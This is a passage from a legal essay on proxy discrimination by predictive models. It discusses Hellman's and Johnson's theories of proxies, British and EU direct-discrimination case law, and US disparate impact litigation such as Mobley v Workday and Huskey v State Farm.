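Hellman does not think working on the definition will show which test is correct. Each test describes a way people really use the word "proxy". She argues that people want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on the postcode as if the bank had based it on race. If so, the bank must meet the same high standard of justification as if it had used race openly, but it has not necessarily acted unlawfully.

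What counts as a proxy depends on what the concept is for. If Sarah cannot attend a club meeting and authorises Paul to vote for her, he is her proxy regardless of how often they agree. If the club's president could choose who votes for Sarah, the rules might still call that person her proxy, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of giving her a vote.

Hellman thinks one has to decide what discrimination is before choosing a test for proxies in discrimination. In her example, Jack is deciding whether to hire Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is black. He consciously rejects race as a reason, but unconsciously thinks less of Jamal's qualifications because Jamal is black, and hires Jane. If discriminating by race means taking race as one's reason, Jack has not discriminated, and only a test based on intention can be right. The other tests all remain possible if it is enough that race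 caused the decision, in which case Jack has discriminated.

Deciding what counts as a proxy also requires deciding why the law protects some characteristics and not others. Hellman thinks treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so an input is a proxy if using it expresses much the same thing as using race or sex itself. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because people know what kind of college it is. The bank's postcodes are a less clear case, but they are a plausible proxy for race because people associate refusing loans by area with a history of racism.

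To admit more black and Latino students, a university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college. On Hellman's view, this preference is not a proxy, because it does not demean anyone as a racial preference might. The US Attorney General took a different view in a July 2025 memorandum, under which neutral criteria that function as proxies are unlawful if an institution uses them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

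Hellman does not apply her own view to the support group, and demeaning treatment may not be the main reason for restricting the use of genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz write that one aim of anti-discrimination laws is to avoid deterring socially valuable behaviour. If joining a support group raised the price of life insurance, some people would not join, whether or not the higher premium demeaned them. That is a good reason to treat membership like genetic information. Another aim they list is to limit or reverse the effects of past discrimination, which would favour a test more like Johnson's for race. The best test may therefore differ between protected characteristics.

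Hellman's approach also makes it less urgent to settle what race or disability consists of, the problem Hu raised about causal explanations. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it, because the law would treat the refusal the same either way.

Johnson aims to describe what proxies are, not how the law should treat them. Hellman doubts that Johnson succeeds, because Johnson relies on whether a case feels "morally dubious" to decide whether it involves a proxy. Johnson could reply that such feelings are only evidence that a case involves a proxy. Doctors use pain to find injuries, but pain is not part of the definition of an injury. Johnson already calls her method a heuristic and admits it is fallible.

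Johnson could add that the description has to come first, because a court needs some reason to connect a postcode with race before treating it as if it were race. The title of her article uses "intentional" in two senses. A proxy need not be deliberate, but it must be *about* the protected group, in the sense in which a word is about something. Her account of what the postcode is about would give the court a reason to connect the two.

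This answers the objection that her definition contains a hidden moral judgement. It helps less with the support group. Many people feel that charging its members more is dubious, and if such feelings are evidence of a proxy, they are also evidence against a theory that implies there is no proxy in this case.

### Claims based on effects

A court can hear a claim of indirect discrimination without choosing between these tests. Prince and Schwarcz say that whether disparate impact alone should be grounds for a claim is a separate question from proxy discrimination. In their BRCA example, membership of the Facebook group is not a proxy for race, but the insurer's model may still lead to African Americans paying more. They could challenge that effect where disparate impact law covers the insurer.

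Similarly, a member of group B who lives in Y could challenge the lender's rule of lending only in X. If the groups differ by race, the approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent show the disadvantage to group B, and her own refusal shows the disadvantage to her. She does not have to show that the district predicts repayment through group membership, that discrimination created the two districts, or that anyone at the lender wanted to avoid her group. She would need to argue about proxies only if she also claimed direct discrimination.

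The 10-point gap within each group becomes relevant when the lender tries to justify the rule, because it shows that the district helps predict repayment even among applicants from the same group. Without that gap, the lender would in effect be choosing customers by group. But even with it, the rule excludes 800 members of group B in Y, of whom 560 would have repaid. If the records of rent payments would work equally well, the lender would struggle to show that it needs to exclude them.

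## Free swimming at pension age: when a proxy counts as direct discrimination

British courts take their rule on proxies in direct discrimination claims from a dispute over swimming pool charges. Eastleigh Borough Council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay 75p. He claimed sex discrimination.

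In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the Court of Appeal rejected Mr James's claim because it looked at the council's reason for the rule, which was to help pensioners. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this by a majority. According to the case summary *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, Lord Bridge held that "pensionable age" was just shorthand for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man. A sign at the pool giving the two ages would plainly have treated men less favourably because of their sex, and using the shorthand made no difference. The Lords asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. Brightmine's *Gender-based criteria are directly discriminatory* explains that he did not also have to prove that his sex was the council's subjective reason.

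The pension ages stayed unequal after the ruling. Two weeks later, a minister told Parliament that the ruling had no effect on social security law, according to Hansard (1990). So a council could discriminate unlawfully by using a criterion that the state could keep using for pensions. A developer who builds an official category into a model runs the same risk.

Because the discrimination was direct, the council could not argue that its rule was a proportionate way to help people with low incomes. Predictive accuracy is no defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. Besides age, there are a few exceptions to the rule that direct discrimination cannot be justified. *Coll v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017) concerned hostels for people released from prison. There were 94 for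 men and six for women, and none of the women's hostels were in London. The UK Supreme Court found direct sex discrimination, but the government could still try to justify it under a provision of the Equality Act.

### How exact is an exact correspondence?

In *Essop*, which Employment Cases Update reproduces in full, Lady Hale restated the rule from *James*. If a criterion "exactly corresponds" with a protected characteristic, it is a proxy for it, and using it is direct discrimination. The barrister Dee Masters, in *Identifying direct discrimination in "proxy cases"* (2017), describes three cases in which the Supreme Court applied this rule:

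- In *Preddy v Bull*, a hotel refused double rooms to unmarried couples when only heterosexual couples could marry. A majority found direct discrimination against two men in a civil partnership.
- In *Patmalniece*, a Latvian claimant could not get a state pension top-up because of a residence test. Some British nationals would also have failed the test, so it was not direct discrimination by nationality.
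- In *Onu v Taiwo*, employers mistreated domestic workers whose visas made them dependent on their employers. This was not direct race discrimination, because many other foreign nationals did not share that vulnerability.

In the successful cases, the proxy matched the protected characteristic exactly only among comparable people. Women under 60 had to pay at Eastleigh's pool and men over 65 did not, so sex decided who paid only among people aged 60 to 64. The hotel turned away unmarried heterosexual couples too, so sexual orientation made a difference only between couples who had formalised their relationship.

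It is also unclear in which direction the correspondence must hold. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* says the British rule requires everyone disadvantaged by the criterion to have the protected characteristic, though some people with the characteristic may not be disadvantaged. *Onu* is hard to reconcile with this, because the court found no exact correspondence even though every worker with such a visa was a foreign national.

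Lady Hale's remark about the Home Office test concerns the opposite pattern. If every minority candidate had failed, everyone who passed would have been white, but with a white pass rate of 60 per cent, 40 of every 100 white candidates would have failed too. That may be why she called such a case only "closer to" direct discrimination. She may also have had in mind that the test set the same pass mark for everyone, whereas the pension rules set a different age for each sex.

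A small employer's figures could show this pattern by chance. If each minority candidate has a 24 per cent chance of passing, the first five will all fail about one time in four.

### Scores that almost match

In Grimmelmann and Westreich's sample of four police officers, the scores match species perfectly. If thousands of applicants showed the same pattern, a British claimant could argue that the score was a proxy for species, as pension age was for sex. The scores would be her main evidence, and she might not need to know how the model produced them.

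Most models do not divide people so cleanly. The insurer in the recruitment example shortlisted 240 women, so its cut-off cannot be an exact proxy for sex. Even a very strong correlation with sex would not make it one. Suppose that ten independent details are each twice as common in women's applications as in men's. An employer that rejected everyone with all ten would reject about one man for every thousand women, so it could still try to justify the rule.

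It would be odd for the defence to depend on that one man if only the numbers mattered. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Hilde Weerts, Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, Reuben Binns and Jeremias Adams-Prassl, explains the boundary better. It argues that courts look for a deterministic link, not a statistical one, although no court has expressly adopted this test. Mr James would certainly have reached pension age if he had been a woman, whereas a woman whose application contains the ten details might have written much the same application if she had been a man.

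EU law seems to allow a looser link. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs at work was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Someone wearing a large political badge would also break that rule, so the correspondence is not exact.

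The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about Danish public housing. A Danish law requires cuts in family housing in certain deprived areas where more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to the Court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), such a criterion can be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin even though it covers several ethnic origins. The documents legislators worked from may help to prove the link. The Court left the decision to the Danish court. EU Law Analysis (2026) reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had concluded that the discrimination was direct.

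The British rule would be hard to satisfy, because nearly half the people in such an area might have no immigrant background and still risk losing their homes. The ruling offers only limited help against a model that marks down certain postcodes, because the Danish law mentions the residents' origins, while a trained model may contain only postcodes and their weights.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

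Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl divide the inquiry into two steps. The first is proxy *capacity*, which is whether an input, or a combination of inputs, is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. The second is proxy *use*, which is whether the model applies it in a way that leads to less favourable treatment. For example, a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a program that checks whether the person is wearing glasses may not use that information.

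To show capacity, a claimant needs evidence of a strong association and a reason to think that the input would have been different but for the characteristic. The Adult census records, which cover 48,842 Americans, illustrate why she needs both. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Its mutual information with sex is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because values such as "not in family" reveal little about sex. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives are women. Because "husband" and "wife" are gendered by definition, the four exceptions are presumably recording errors, and it would be absurd to let a lender use them as a defence.

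Conversely, all 23 people in the records who were born in Laos belong to the category "Asian-Pac-Islander". But 23 people are very few, and someone of another race could have been born in Laos. The Court of Justice has also held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

Inputs can also reveal a protected characteristic in combination when none does so alone. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in 2000. Neither having attended the school nor being over 50 reveals an applicant's sex, but an applicant who meets both conditions must be a man. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* treats a requirement to meet both as directly discriminatory. But this does not fit the paper's own account of the British rule, because although everyone who benefits is a man, many men lose out too.

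An analyst can look for such combinations by training a second model, of the same type as the employer's, to predict sex from the suspect inputs. But a wide search will turn up coincidences. The insurer's 60 inputs form 1,770 pairs. If each pair picked out five applicants from a pool that was half women, about 55 pairs would pick out only women by chance. Nobody knows how complicated a combination a court would accept.

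Proxy use is easier to test for a single input. An analyst with access to the model can change "wife" to "husband", leave everything else alone, and see whether the score rises. The input must have had a significant influence on the decision, but it need not be the main reason. A protected characteristic that was only part of the background is not enough. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened but for her sex. The tribunal found that the reason was the end of the relationship.

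A photograph has no single value for skin colour that an analyst can change. Software can show which pixels affect a result most, but not whether they matter because of skin colour or something else about the face. A proper test needs images that differ only in skin colour. Writing style presents a similar problem, but an analyst can easily delete the word "women's" from a résumé and score it again.

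The two steps are meant to identify the clearest cases. A model that passes both may still discriminate directly in some other way.

### Neither direct nor indirect?

Some philosophers think the use of a perfect proxy fits neither of the law's categories, direct and indirect discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* illustrates the problem with an imaginary world in which every woman is shorter than 5 feet 10 inches and every man is taller. An employer who dismisses everyone below that height dismisses all the women and none of the men. The employer has only height in mind, so this does not look like direct discrimination. It does not look like indirect discrimination either, because the rule works exactly as if the employer had sorted people by sex.

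Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), therefore propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination. They think it best describes important kinds of algorithmic discrimination and some discrimination that results from people's implicit biases. The lawyer Capellà Ricart, in *Discriminación algorítmica* (2024), also argues that the division into direct and indirect discrimination is inadequate for algorithms.

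The argument assumes that direct discrimination requires the decision-maker to represent the victim as having the protected characteristic, which British law does not require. Mr James would still have won if the cashier at Eastleigh had asked only to see a pension book and had not thought about anyone's sex. British courts can therefore manage without a third category, but this doesn't show that their classification is right.

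The best philosophical reply is to define discrimination by what explains the disadvantage, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If a person's sex explains why she lost out, the discrimination is direct when the explanation depends on a representation of her sex and indirect otherwise, so there is no third category. The height rule is indirect, however closely height tracks sex. If nobody can tell whether a hiring model's internal values represent sex, the discrimination is still either direct or indirect, but we do not know which.

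This reply would make the cashier's case one of indirect discrimination, contrary to *James*. It also depends on whether a model's internal values count as a representation in the relevant sense. But the label matters to a claimant mainly because it determines whether the employer may offer a justification, and a court that adopted a third category would still have to decide whether to allow one.

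### Which claim should she bring?

The woman the insurer rejected with a score of 57 has a fairly simple indirect discrimination claim. She needs to show only the selection rates and her own result, but the insurer can still try to justify its cut-off.

Now suppose she once played in a women's rugby team, and the model deducts six points for this but nothing for playing in a men's team. Without the deduction she would have scored 63 and got an interview. Only women can lose points this way, so she has a good claim of direct discrimination, and the quality of the insurer's trainees is no defence. She would not need the selection rates either, because her claim would be just as good if the model had shortlisted equal numbers of men and women.

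But she has to find the deduction. An explanation of her score under data protection law might mention it. Otherwise she would need access to the model, or an order requiring the insurer to score altered applications. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) identifies two main obstacles for job applicants, the burden of proof and the uncertainty about when discrimination by proxy counts as direct.

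A direct discrimination claim may be hardest to bring where it would help the claimant most. A ride-hailing company could argue that facial recognition is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe, even if it makes more mistakes with some groups. The company could not use that defence against a direct claim, but the claimant would have to show that the software used skin colour, which is particularly hard to prove from photographs.

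A claimant can sometimes rely on evidence about people instead of evidence about the model. Masters points out that a claimant does not need an exact correspondence if a manager only pretends to apply neutral criteria. An email in which a manager asked for a model that would keep women out could therefore support a claim of direct discrimination, even if the model also rejected many men.

In *Coll*, Lady Hale held that the same conduct cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination, but a claimant can argue that it is direct and, if that fails, that it is indirect. If the insurer's documents contain nothing like the rugby deduction, the insurer will still have to justify its cut-off.

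## Workday and State Farm: unexplained disparities in American courts

Unlike the rejected applicant in the British example, who knows how many men and women the insurer shortlisted, the plaintiffs in the leading American case about hiring software began with no such figures. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose software many employers use to collect and screen job applications. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that the software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin has mainly decided what the plaintiffs must allege and who may join them.

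### A hundred rejections

Mobley is black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He says that one job closely matched the work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor, and that he applied for another at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

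His first complaint failed in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Lin found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools he was challenging. He amended the complaint, and the federal employment regulator supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). In July 2024 Lin let his disparate impact claims about race, age and disability go ahead.

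Workday had argued that anti-discrimination law does not cover a software vendor. Lin held that it can cover a vendor acting as an employer's agent. She also held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that secretly built its tool to exclude graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

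The same order, published as *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), lists the three elements of a disparate impact claim: a specific employment practice, a disparity, and a causal link between them. The practice was the use of Workday's tools to screen applicants. For the disparity, Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. For causation, she relied on the number and timing of the rejections, and on allegations that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. Mobley also alleged that some tools used personality tests on which people with depression do worse, and he cited research on similar systems.

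Mobley thus had to describe a plausible way for the tools to disadvantage people like him and allege facts suggesting that they had. He could do this without alleging which inputs lowered his scores, how much weight they had, or why older or black applicants did worse.

Lin's comparison is generous to Mobley. A hundred different applicants would have different work histories and referees, but Mobley's applications were all his own, so a weakness unrelated to his race, age or health could explain every rejection. Long runs of rejections are also common when few applications succeed. If employers took 3 per cent of applications further, someone with average prospects who applied 100 times would have about a 5 per cent chance of being rejected every time (0.97<sup>100</sup>). Among a million such people, nearly 48,000 would have a record like his. Workday has since said that he and his fellow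 plaintiffs lacked the minimum qualifications for some jobs, and that they did get some interviews or offers. The allegations justified looking for better evidence, but they would be weak proof at trial.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Her reason was narrower than Swisher's explanation that an algorithm has no intent. She accepted that Mobley had plausibly disclosed his race and age, since his applications mentioned a degree from Morehouse, a historically black college, and his graduation in 1995, but a company can have such information without intending to use it.

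### Applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar. Workday can ask Lin to break up the group once both sides have more evidence.

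One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this was not a recommendation and that employers could ignore it or switch it off. Lin thought a person with a "low" score might well count as someone the tool had not recommended. But if an employer chose its own screening criteria, Workday's software would be no different from a spreadsheet, and the applicant would not belong to the group.

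Lin treated the injury as having to compete on an unequal footing, so members can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have been hired. Proving that someone was rejected because of a score would require evidence about each employer's decision. Members' qualifications may still matter if they want damages. The *Essop* claimants likewise did not have to show that they would have passed a fair test.

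Workday also objected that its tools might have different effects at different employers. Lin replied that plaintiffs can prove the overall effect of a common policy with statistics even if some employers show no disparity. That is right, but combined figures can also show a disparity when no employer has one. Suppose that, regardless of age, the tool recommends half of the applicants to a supermarket and a tenth of the applicants to a bank. Of 1,000 older applicants, 200 apply to the supermarket and 800 to the bank. Of 1,000 younger applicants, 800 apply to the supermarket and 200 to the bank. The tool then recommends 180 of the older applicants and 420 of the younger ones. An expert would need to compare applicants for the same job before combining the results.

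Employers may not record applicants' ages, so Lin suggested using graduation years to find members of the group. Mobley says graduation years are among the details that can reveal an applicant's age to the software.

The group could be very large, since Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. But the claim depends on a disputed reading of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under it. In March 2026, Lin held that they can, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case, records that on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately.

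### "Proxy indicators" of illness

Mobley's fellow plaintiff Jill Hughes is a cancer survivor with asthma. In the same March ruling, Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Allegations about personality tests might help someone with depression, but they do not suggest how software would disadvantage someone with asthma. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect either of Hughes's conditions in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026).

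Lin allowed Hughes to file a new complaint. It alleges that hiring tools can use employment gaps, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which are "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) described it as a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability.

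The ruling on proxies was narrow. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had argued that Hughes lacked permission to add a theory about proxies, and that Lin held that she had it. Underwood adds in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast by the same law firm, Duane Morris, that Workday did not challenge whether the allegations were sufficient. HR Dive reports that Lin thought the new complaint had strengthened the claim by connecting Hughes's rejections with medical leave and recovery, but nobody had asked Lin to decide how strong such a connection must be.

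The *Essop* claimants, who did not have to explain their disadvantage, had pass rates for each group. Hughes had no comparable figures, so she needed a plausible account of how Workday's tools work to make the disparity believable. If she could show that the tools gave low scores to 60 per cent of applicants with a history of cancer and 40 per cent of other applicants for the same jobs, she would have much less need to describe how this happens. American disability law also forbids selection criteria that screen out a particular disabled person, so group figures are not always necessary, but she would still have to connect the criteria with her disability.

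Her complaint also alleges more than she needs, since it refers to tools that screen people out because of "inferred health status". For a disparate impact claim, it would be enough that breaks from work lower applicants' scores and that people with her conditions have more of them, even if the software infers nothing about her health. An employer would then have to justify the effect even if the model treated a year off for chemotherapy the same as a year off for travel.

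### Who has the figures?

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the evidence that would replace these allegations. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over data from its own bias tests. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (2026) reports that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had chosen it and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

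Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and she encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves. She did order Workday to produce reports on the composition of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It also says that its tools assess only job qualifications and that employers make the decisions. If the test results support these claims, Workday could offer them in evidence, though it would then probably have to disclose the rest of its results. In Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional case, an employer that refuses to let anyone examine its model loses the right to rely on the model's accuracy.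 American law imposes no such penalty at this stage, and the plaintiffs must find the figures elsewhere. Meta was in a harder position under Dutch law, because the test advertisements had already raised a presumption that only Meta's own records could rebut.

### Can a model be a single practice?

An American plaintiff with good statistics still has to connect the disparity to a particular practice. The rule comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. Most of the unskilled workers on the canning lines were Filipino or Alaska Native, and most of those in better-paid jobs were white. The workers blamed several practices, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not rely on the overall imbalance and had to show that a specific practice caused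 a significant disparity.

This rule could defeat almost any claim if courts applied it to a model's inputs. In the British insurer's model, for example, none of the 60 inputs alone accounted for the gap between men and women. Swisher argues that plaintiffs face an unrealistic burden because a disparity can emerge from many features together.

Congress softened the rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under Title VII, a plaintiff must still show that each practice she challenges causes a disparate impact. But if she shows that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

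When a model's inputs work as substitutes for each other, a court should accept that they are inseparable for the purpose of analysis, even if the employer objects that its engineers can remove one, retrain the model and measure the difference. Those differences do not add up to the whole disparity. Suppose two inputs carry the same information about sex, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the disparity, so an analyst who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Methods such as SHAP would divide the responsibility between them, but only by a mathematical convention, which does not establish each input's own share of the effect.

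Opacity alone is a less reliable reason. A plaintiff who cannot separate a model's elements because she cannot see inside it has not shown that they are inseparable. She has the burden of proof, and an employer might offer to let her expert run the experiments.

The plaintiff can usually avoid the argument by challenging the use of the score. Courts do not expect someone who challenges a written exam to identify the unfair questions. The official memorandum on the 1991 Act treats closely connected requirements in much the same way, giving the example of height and weight limits that an employer uses together to measure strength. The inputs to a model that combines 60 of them into a score are at least as closely connected. The statutory exception is more useful when a score is only one part of a process. If recruiters mix scores with their own impressions and keep no record of which mattered,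 it may be impossible to tell which stage excluded more women.

The exception does not apply to the claim that Lin has certified, because Congress added it to Title VII but not to the age discrimination statute. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. Older police officers had challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger rises to officers with less service, and they lost partly because they had not identified a specific practice within the plan that harmed older workers. Workday might argue that its recommendation system is more like that pay plan than like an exam. Lin has so far treated the system as a single policy, but she has left open whether the evidence will show that it works as one.

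Employers can also defend age claims more easily, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age and don't have to prove business necessity. A model that matches skills with job postings might well meet this test even if a less discriminatory model was available.

### State Farm's claims handling

The plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* had statistical evidence of a disparity from the start, but its link to the software was less certain. Jacqueline Huskey, a black homeowner in Illinois, sued her insurer in 2022 over its handling of a claim for storm damage. She alleged that State Farm uses algorithms to decide which claims need closer scrutiny, and that these algorithms subject black customers to more scrutiny. Her lawyers had commissioned a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which black homeowners reported more paperwork and longer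 delays than white ones.

In September 2023 a federal court in Chicago allowed a disparate impact claim against State Farm to proceed under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. Swisher notes that the claim survived under the provision covering the terms of housing and services connected with it. The court dismissed claims under two other provisions but let the plaintiffs replead them. It accepted that statistical disparities, together with allegations about how algorithms like State Farm's can reproduce bias, made a causal link plausible. The plaintiffs did not have to identify an input or explain the model. No court seems to have decided since then whether State Farm's software discriminates.

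The survey measured what happened to customers, and an algorithm was only one possible cause. Human adjusters might have caused the delays, or black customers might have had older roofs and so more complicated claims. In *Essop*, failing the test clearly kept people from promotion, because the Home Office required them to pass it. To prove a similar link, Huskey would need records of which claims the software flagged and what happened to them afterwards. If those records showed that the software flagged black customers' claims more often, and that the extra checks delayed flagged claims, she would have established that the practice caused a disadvantage. The age of the roofs would then be a possible context factor, or part of State Farm's justification, though State Farm could argue that the claims were not comparable.

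### What makes causation "robust"?

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a charity complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to developments in black inner-city areas of Dallas and too few to developments in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it said that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" is meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". When the case returned to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the imbalance.

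Lower courts have read the requirement in different ways. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a landlord in Virginia required every adult tenant to prove they were in the country legally. The trial court thought the Latino tenants' difficulty came from their immigration status, not their ethnicity. The appeals court disagreed. About 36 per cent of Virginia's Latino population were undocumented, compared with under 4 per cent of everyone else, so the policy was likely to exclude Latinos far more often. Although the landlord had not caused this difference in immigration status, its policy made housing depend on that status.

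The following year, in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property*, another appeals court rejected a challenge to landlords who refused tenants with government housing vouchers. Most voucher holders in Dallas were black. The majority held that the complaint did not show that the policy, rather than the city's existing demographics, had caused the disparity.

The Virginia ruling requires about the same link as *Essop*, namely that the disadvantage would not occur without the rule. The Dallas ruling requires more, since a defendant can avoid liability by pointing to a contextual factor that predates its policy. Under that approach, the Home Office could have answered the claimants in *Essop* by showing that unequal schooling explained the pass rates. If claimants must rule out such causes themselves, those in *Essop* would have lost, because nobody knew what caused the gap.

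The Virginia approach is more convincing. Almost every disparate impact depends on some difference that the defendant did not create, including in the classic case of a height requirement. If that were a defence, little would remain of the claim that the Supreme Court had just recognised. The Court worried that defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, but requiring a definite policy with a demonstrable effect already partly addresses that concern. Even on the generous reading, though, the American Court wanted judges to dispose of weak cases promptly, before defendants have to justify anything, whereas Lady Hale thought courts had been too reluctant to reach the question of justification.

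### Defending a model input by input

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have made a model's inputs the centre of the case. A lender, landlord or insurer whose model had a disparate impact could have defeated the claim in any of three ways:

- by listing the main inputs, showing that none relied materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics, and showing that the model predicted credit risk or something similarly legitimate;
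- by showing that a recognised third party that sets industry standards produced or maintained the model, and that the defendant used it as intended;
- by showing that a neutral expert had validated the model and found no such proxies among its inputs.

The first of these defences does not account for how weak proxies can combine into a strong one. A company could review its inputs honestly, find nothing objectionable, and still keep a model that sorts people largely by sex. Under the second defence, the plaintiff would have had to turn to the vendor, which might reply, as Workday did, that anti-discrimination law does not cover software companies.

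HUD received more than 45,000 comments, many of them hostile, and in the final rule of September 2020 it replaced these defences with a general one for policies that predict an outcome. A lender accused of refusing too many black applicants could show that the black borrowers it accepted defaulted at least as often as comparable white ones, so its model had not exaggerated their risk. The fictional police department's model would do well on a similar test, because its average error was zero for both carnivores and herbivores, even though it detected only species.

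The final rule never took effect because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended it in October 2020. In 2023 HUD restored its 2013 rule, which has no special defence for models. Under that rule, a defendant must show that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

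### What remains of disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the resulting legal landscape as fractured. An executive order can change what agencies investigate and which regulations they propose to repeal, but it cannot amend a statute or stop a private person from suing under one. How much of disparate impact liability survives therefore depends on the legal source of each kind of claim.

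| Field | Source of the claim | Main federal changes | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex, religion | Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to set out the claim | EEOC told staff in September 2025 to close charges based only on disparate impact | Still possible |
| Employment: age | Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2005 | The same EEOC policy | Possible for employees; courts disagree about applicants |
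| Housing | Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2015 | HUD moved in January 2026 to remove its regulations | Still possible |
| Credit | Regulation and lower-court rulings; the Supreme Court has not decided | Bank regulator stopped examining for it in July 2025; the consumer finance bureau moved against it that November | Possible, but open to challenge |
| Programmes with federal funding: race | Agency regulations | Justice Department repealed its own regulations in December 2025 | None since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 |

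The employment statutes are the most secure. A worker must normally complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but when the agency closes a charge it gives her notice that she may sue within 90 days. She does lose the agency's power to investigate, which matters most to someone who cannot see how a model treated other applicants. The agency's position has also changed. In 2024 it supported Mobley in court, but in June 2026 the Justice Department advised it in an opinion that business necessity requires very little of employers. Courts do not have to accept that advice, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) they have had to interpret statutes for themselves. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, as Lin did with the EEOC's older view of age claims.

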